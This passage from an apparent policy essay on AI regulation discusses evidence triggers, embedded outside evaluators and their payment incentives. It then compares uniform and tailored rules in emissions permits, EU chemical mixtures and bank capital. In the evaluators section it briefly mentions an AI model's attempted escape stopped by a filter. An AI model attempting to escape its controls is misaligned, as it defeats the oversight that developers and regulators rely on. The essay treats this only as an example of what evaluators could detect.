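Deciding when to act is harder. Even a well-staffed agency can watch a hazard grow and do nothing, because the evidence will rarely be conclusive and somebody will always lose from a restriction. A government could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a rule. For example, it could commit to restricting laboratory help for anonymous users if AI tripled the success rate in a repeat of the novice trial.

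Preparation does little against a disaster that comes without warning. Winter and Bullock accept that risk partly because they assume the benefits of very advanced AI will probably outweigh its dangers. Some hazards are both sudden and irreversible, such as the release of a downloadable model that could help make a pathogen. For these, a temporary restriction during the preparations may be the better way to keep options open, because a government cannot recall a model after its release.

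### Evaluators and reports

Regulators also need people who can see what developers see. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI promised to match this. These evaluators could examine models before release and ask for tests that the company had not planned. They could also learn about failures that never become incidents, such as an attempted escape that a filter stopped.

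How evaluators are paid affects how carefully they test. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that choose whether to invest in good testing. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can remove their incentive to test well. Suppose good testing costs an evaluator 1, and the government pays 5 for each unsafe company the evaluator catches. If companies know that the testing is good, they behave safely, so the evaluator catches nobody and loses 1. The evaluator would do better not to test properly, but then the companies have no reason to behave safely.

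Bova and colleagues would pay evaluators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With a payment of 2, a good evaluator of safe companies earns 1 after its costs, and a careless one risks earning nothing. Even with outside evaluators, the government needs enough expertise of its own to discover what they missed.

Evaluators can measure what a system can do, but a regulator also needs to know what happens after release. Incident reports help, but they leave out the harms that AI prevents. Suppose that attackers use AI to break into 40 hospitals in a year, while 400 others use it to repair flaws that attackers would have exploited. A register of break-ins alone would make it look as if AI's ability to find flaws only worsens the hazard. Developers and hospitals could also report serious flaws that AI helped them repair, although nobody can be sure how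 many of those flaws an attacker would have found.

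## What other fields found when they compared uniform and tailored rules

Regulators of air pollution, chemicals and banks have collected evidence for much longer than regulators of AI. In each field, researchers have compared uniform rules with rules tailored to the danger each source poses.

### Air pollution permits weighted by damage

From 2003 to 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited summer emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. Its NOx Budget Program covered 1,769 power-generating units in the eastern United States. The agency fixed the total number of permits, and power companies could trade them. A permit cost the same everywhere, although a ton of pollution does much more harm upwind of a city than in an empty area.

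A regulator could weight the permits by harm, so that a plant whose pollution does three times as much harm per ton would need three times as many permits per ton. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, point out that this always raises welfare if the regulator has perfect information. But they estimated that weighted permits would have done worse than uniform ones in the real programme, because cutting pollution seems to have cost more than expected.

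A hypothetical example with two plants shows how this can happen. A ton of pollution from the city plant does $30 of harm, and a ton from the country plant does $10. The regulator expects the first ton cut at either plant to cost about $1, the second about $2, and so on. It can issue uniform permits that require 40 tons of cuts in total, or weighted permits that require cuts worth $1,000 in avoided harm. It can also tax each ton at $20 everywhere, or at $30 in the city and $10 in the country. Then cutting pollution at the city plant turns out to cost twice as much as expected.

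| Policy | Net benefit if costs are as expected | Tons cut if the city plant's costs double (city, country) | Net benefit if the city plant's costs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform permits | $400 | 13, 27 | $133 |
| Weighted permits | $500 | 27, 18 | $91 |
| Uniform tax | $400 | 10, 20 | $200 |
| Tailored tax | $500 | 15, 10 | $275 |

The weighted permits still require $1,000 of avoided harm, so the city plant has to make deep cuts however expensive they are. Uniform permits let the country plant make most of the cuts, which saves more money than the extra harm costs.

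Under a tax, each plant cuts pollution until the next ton would cost more than paying the tax, so plants cut less when cutting proves expensive. The published version of the paper, Fowlie and Muller (2019), finds that the best tailored tax beats a uniform one even when costs differ from what was expected, while the best tailored permits may not beat uniform permits.

The tailored tax also requires less information than one might expect. In the appendices, Fowlie and Muller derive the best tax on each plant as simply the harm done by one more ton there, which the regulator can set without knowing the plant's costs. The best uniform tax is

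$$\tau = \frac{\beta_H\delta_L+\beta_L\delta_H}{\beta_H+\beta_L},$$

where $\delta_H$ and $\delta_L$ are the harm per ton at the high-damage and low-damage plants, and $\beta_H$ and $\beta_L$ measure how quickly their costs rise. A regulator that insists on one rate therefore needs to know about costs as well as harm.

A tailored tax can still do worse than a uniform one if the regulator misjudges the harm. The equations in the appendices imply that tailoring is better only if the true difference in harm between the plants is more than half the estimated difference. In the example, the regulator thinks a ton from the city plant does $20 more harm than one from the country plant. If the true difference is $12, tailoring still helps a little, but if it is $8, the uniform tax is better. If the regulator has the size of the difference right but may be wrong about which plant does more harm, it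 must be more than 75 per cent sure for tailoring to be the better choice, the same threshold as for a full correction in the equal-odds model.

Pollution was a good candidate for tailoring because the harm from one plant depended very little on the others. Fowlie and Muller checked this by simulating emissions cuts at 565 power-generating units. Eliminating all the units' emissions raised the average harm from one more ton only from $1,705 to $1,840. At the most sensitive power station, in West Virginia, the harm rose by 17 per cent. An AI regulator has no similar evidence that it can add up harms from different systems.

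The permit market was uniform only in its price. Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, compared it with a rule that would have made every coal unit cut its emissions by the same percentage. They calculated the cost of each unit's cuts by comparing its actual emissions with an estimate of what it would have emitted without the programme. The market cost about $413 million. Equal percentage cuts would have cost around six times as much for the same total reduction, with similar benefits for air quality.

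Six times $413 million is about $2.5 billion, the same as the estimate of the programme's benefits that Deschenes and Weber cite. On these figures, requiring the same percentage cut from every unit would have cancelled out almost all of the benefits. This working paper has not been peer reviewed, but the cost difference is so large that the market would probably still be much less expensive even if the estimate were substantially wrong. The market cost less because units that could cut pollution cheaply cut a lot, while some others increased their emissions.

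For AI, a fixed restriction on a capability is more like a permit than a tax. Suppose a regulator orders developers to block 95 per cent of dangerous biology requests, expecting little effect on vaccine research, but the filters also block a third of that research. The developers still have to meet the target. If they paid a tax on the harm instead, they could use a weaker filter.

That flexibility is a disadvantage when a little more of an activity could be disastrous. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman showed that when costs are uncertain, a fixed limit does better than a price if the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the cost of preventing it. Fowlie and Muller assume the same harm from every ton at a given plant, which favours prices. The theft of a dangerous model is closer to the case that favours a fixed limit, because one stolen copy may cause nearly all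 the damage.

### Chemicals that are safe one at a time

The EU's main law on chemicals, REACH, mostly requires companies to assess one substance at a time. A company calculates a substance's *risk quotient* by dividing the exposure of people or wildlife to it by the highest exposure considered safe. The substance passes if the quotient is no more than 1. Ten substances with quotients of 0.5 would all pass, but if their effects add up, together they would reach five times the safe level.

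Toxicologists usually predict the combined effect of several substances by *concentration addition*, which means adding up their amounts, each weighted by its potency. In *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, a policy article in *Science*, Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025) write that 30 years of evidence supports this method, even for substances that act on the body in different ways. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave rats a mixture of 15 phthalates and pesticides, each at a dose too low to have a visible effect alone. The mixture caused malformations of the reproductive tract. An assessment of chemicals linked to declining sperm quality found combined human exposures between 5 and 100 times the acceptable total.

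Substances can also interact, making their combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Backhaus and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found large departures from the usual predictions in only about 5 per cent of experimental studies. Most of these departures involved a few substances at high concentrations, as in a pesticide product, rather than the complex mixtures found in rivers or blood. Researchers choose which mixtures to study, so the share among real mixtures may differ. With 20,000 chemicals there are about 200 million possible pairs, too many to test.

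Backhaus and colleagues want regulators to use a *mixture allocation factor*, a single number that lowers the limit for every substance. With a factor of 5, a substance passes only if its risk quotient is at most 1/5. Any five substances that pass have a combined quotient of at most 1, if their effects are additive. The table shows what happens to a hypothetical mixture that is over the limit.

| Substance | Present risk quotient | With a factor of 2.5 | With a factor of 5 |
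|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Only the makers of A and B have to act. A factor of 2.5 would have been enough for this mixture, because C, D and E use so little of the safe total. But a factor of 5 does not guarantee that every mixture is safe, because fifty substances with quotients of 0.2 each would all pass and still have a combined quotient of 10.

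This is the "ceiling" version of the factor. Another version could also require the makers of C, D and E to act, even though that would barely reduce risk. PARC, an EU research partnership on chemical risks, reports wide agreement that the second version is unsuitable. It found that civil society groups strongly supported a factor and most regulators cautiously supported one, while business associations worried about the cost.

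The main advantage of the factor is that a company can apply it without knowing which other chemicals its product will mix with. Manufacturers rarely know this, and regulators often do not either. Backhaus and colleagues suggest that unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90 per cent of the toxic effects seen in environmental and human samples. They would start with a factor of 5, the bottom of the 5 to 100 range under discussion, and revise it as data come in. They leave open whether one factor is right for all industrial chemicals or whether different kinds of exposure need different ones.

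Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, prefers targeted measures. Its *Action 6* cites a Cefic-commissioned study of chemicals measured in surface water. About 10 per cent of the samples raised a possible concern about combined exposure, and existing assessments of single substances would have caught about half of those. In the rest, a few substances caused most of the concern, and other laws already cover most of these substances. Cefic would rely on such laws, including rules on factory emissions, water treatment and exposure at work. It fears that a general factor would make many harmless substances "unsafe on paper" and drive some off the market.

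Cefic is right that a uniform factor would sometimes require cuts that achieve nothing. A substance's quotient of 0.5 would have to fall to 0.2 even in a river that contained nothing else harmful. But its water study leaves out chemicals that nobody measured, which matters if unidentified chemicals cause most toxic effects. Its finding that a few substances cause most of the concern also fits the ceiling version quite well, since a ceiling requires cuts only to substances that use up a large share of the safe total. Companies would still have to check all their assessments against the new limit.

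Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner against toxic chemicals, argues in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that a targeted restriction can take more than ten years after a substance's dangers start to become known. Industry may then replace the substance with a similar, less-studied one. A general factor would apply to the replacement from the start, though it would not prevent the substitution.

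The EU has not adopted the factor. The European Commission proposed it in 2020 as part of a wider revision of REACH, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft of the revision in September 2025. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not make a proposal, because she did not think it right to reopen REACH when companies needed legal certainty. El HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos* reports that the Commission later described this as its position "at this stage". In September, El Español still listed simultaneous exposure among the unresolved problems.

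The Commission plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which it can do without Parliament. Cefic had asked for changes to be made only this way, according to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*. The Commission could in principle also add a mixture factor to an annex, as it originally intended, but nothing suggests that it still plans to. The European Commission's *SCHEER* (2026) announced in February that its scientific committee had a mandate on assessing the risks of mixtures, so the technical work continues. The revision failed more because of the politics of regulation than because of any finding about whether a factor would work.

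Like a chemical manufacturer, an AI developer does not know which other products people will combine with its own. A regulator could copy the mixture factor by capping every model's hazardous capability well below the level that would be acceptable if it were the only model. The lower cap would reduce harm if harms from different systems add up, if attackers choose the most capable system, or if an attack needs several systems at once.

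The comparison has two weaknesses. First, toxicologists can convert different chemicals into a common measure of potency, but nobody knows how to measure help with a pathogen and help with a cyberattack on the same scale. Second, a chemical in a river rarely protects people from the other chemicals there, whereas a lower ceiling for every AI model could also weaken the tools that defenders use to find software flaws.

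### Bank capital with and without risk weights

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other lenders. A *leverage ratio* requires the same amount of capital for every £100 of assets, however risky they are. A *risk-weighted* requirement is higher for risky assets than for safe ones.

Suppose the leverage ratio is 3 per cent, and the risk-weighted requirement is 8 per cent of assets after weighting. Business loans are weighted at 100 per cent, and bundles of mortgages with a top credit rating at 20 per cent, because regulators consider them very safe. A crisis then causes the following losses on £100 of each.

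| Asset | Loss | Capital under risk weights | Capital under the leverage ratio | Capital if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | £5 | £8 | £3 | £8 |
| Top-rated mortgage bundles | £2 | £1.60 | £3 | £3 |

A bank with only mortgage bundles fails under the risk weights because the weight for those bundles was too low, and a bank with only business loans fails under the leverage ratio. Both banks survive if regulators apply whichever requirement is higher.

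In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that regulators relied too much on risk weights. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule of thumb, without working out the physics. They thought simple rules could also work better in banking, because complicated ones are fitted too closely to the past. The main international agreement on bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to over 600 in 2010. They found that, among about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio at the end of 2006 helped to predict which would fail in the financial crisis, while the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relationship with failure.

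One reason is that banks have little data on rare events. If a crisis happens in 2 per cent of years, a bank with 20 years of records has a 67 per cent chance of never having seen one. Its estimates of risk may then be precise and much too low. Large banks also had a reason to be optimistic, because they could use their own models to calculate the weights, and a lower weight meant they needed less capital.

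David Aikman and colleagues, also at the Bank of England, tested the argument further in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014). They found that simple methods of setting capital requirements sometimes did better than complex ones, especially when data were limited or extreme losses were relatively common. Simple measures were also often better at predicting the failure of large banks. A short series of yes-or-no questions that combined several measures did about as well as a standard statistical model that used more information. These results support using a few simple measures more strongly than relying on one.

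Both papers use the same crisis, so they provide less evidence than the number of banks suggests. Many of the banks failed from common causes, as in the earlier models of correlated failure, and another measure might have predicted failure better in a different crisis. The leverage ratio may also have predicted failure partly because many of the banks did not have to meet one. Once regulators require a ratio, banks have a reason to meet it as cheaply as they can.

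A flat ratio gives them an easy way to do so. In the example, £3 of capital supports £100 of either asset, so a bank that could earn 4 per cent on business loans and 2 per cent on mortgage bundles would be tempted to sell the bundles and make more loans. A 2017 study of European banks by Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang, *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found that a leverage ratio encouraged some extra risk-taking, but concluded that the additional capital more than offset it. The objection therefore seems correct but not decisive, at least when risk weights also apply.

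A flat ratio can also discourage useful activity. In April 2020, when the market for US government bonds was under strain, the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded these bonds from the leverage calculation for the largest banks. The flat rule had made it expensive for banks to hold very safe assets just when holding more of them was useful. An AI safety rule that slowed defensive tools during a wave of cyberattacks would have a similar flaw.

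International regulators kept both requirements after the crisis. The Basel III agreement added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules, and a 2017 revision limited how far banks could lower their requirements by using their own models. Some evidence supports this combination. In *The more the merrier?* (2021), Marcus Buckmann and colleagues tested which rules would have identified the banks that later failed in the crisis. Used together, a leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding caught the same share of failures with fewer false alarms than any one of them alone.

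AI regulators have even less data on disasters than bank regulators do, and developers produce most of the evidence about their own systems. That strengthens the case for a simple minimum that does not depend on a developer's risk estimates. But it is hard to find an equivalent of bank capital, which absorbs a loss whatever caused it. Insurance can pay for some damage, and protection against theft is useful for any dangerous model, but neither would stop a pathogen once it had spread.

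### What decided each case

For nitrogen oxides, tailored permits did worse than uniform ones, mainly because they could not easily adjust to unexpected costs. Tailored taxes could adjust, so they would have kept their advantage. Knowing how much harm each plant caused did not help enough if the policy required pollution cuts that turned out to be too expensive.

For chemicals, the case for a uniform factor rests on the finding that the effects of substances in a mixture usually add up. If mixtures weakened a substance's effect as often as they strengthened it, tightening every limit would be much harder to defend. The main objection is that a uniform factor also burdens substances that never form a harmful mixture, but in practice the matter was settled politically before anyone could measure that burden.

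Both kinds of bank capital rule failed predictably, because banks could get around a flat ratio by taking more risk and around risk weights by underestimating their risk. Keeping both rules made sense because a bank that got around one would often be constrained by the other.

These regulators mostly knew the direction of an effect but lacked information about its size. They knew that exposure to more toxic chemicals usually adds to the danger and that more capital makes a bank safer. Even the exceptions were often predictable. Cutting nitrogen oxides can increase ozone in some cities, for example, but atmospheric scientists can estimate where. None of the regulators faced the kind of ignorance Ng had in mind, as in tariff reform, where a government may not know whether cutting one tariff will increase or reduce imports of another good. The three cases are therefore a better guide to AI hazards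 whose direction is known, such as laboratory help for anonymous novices, than to flaw-finding tools that might help either attackers or defenders.
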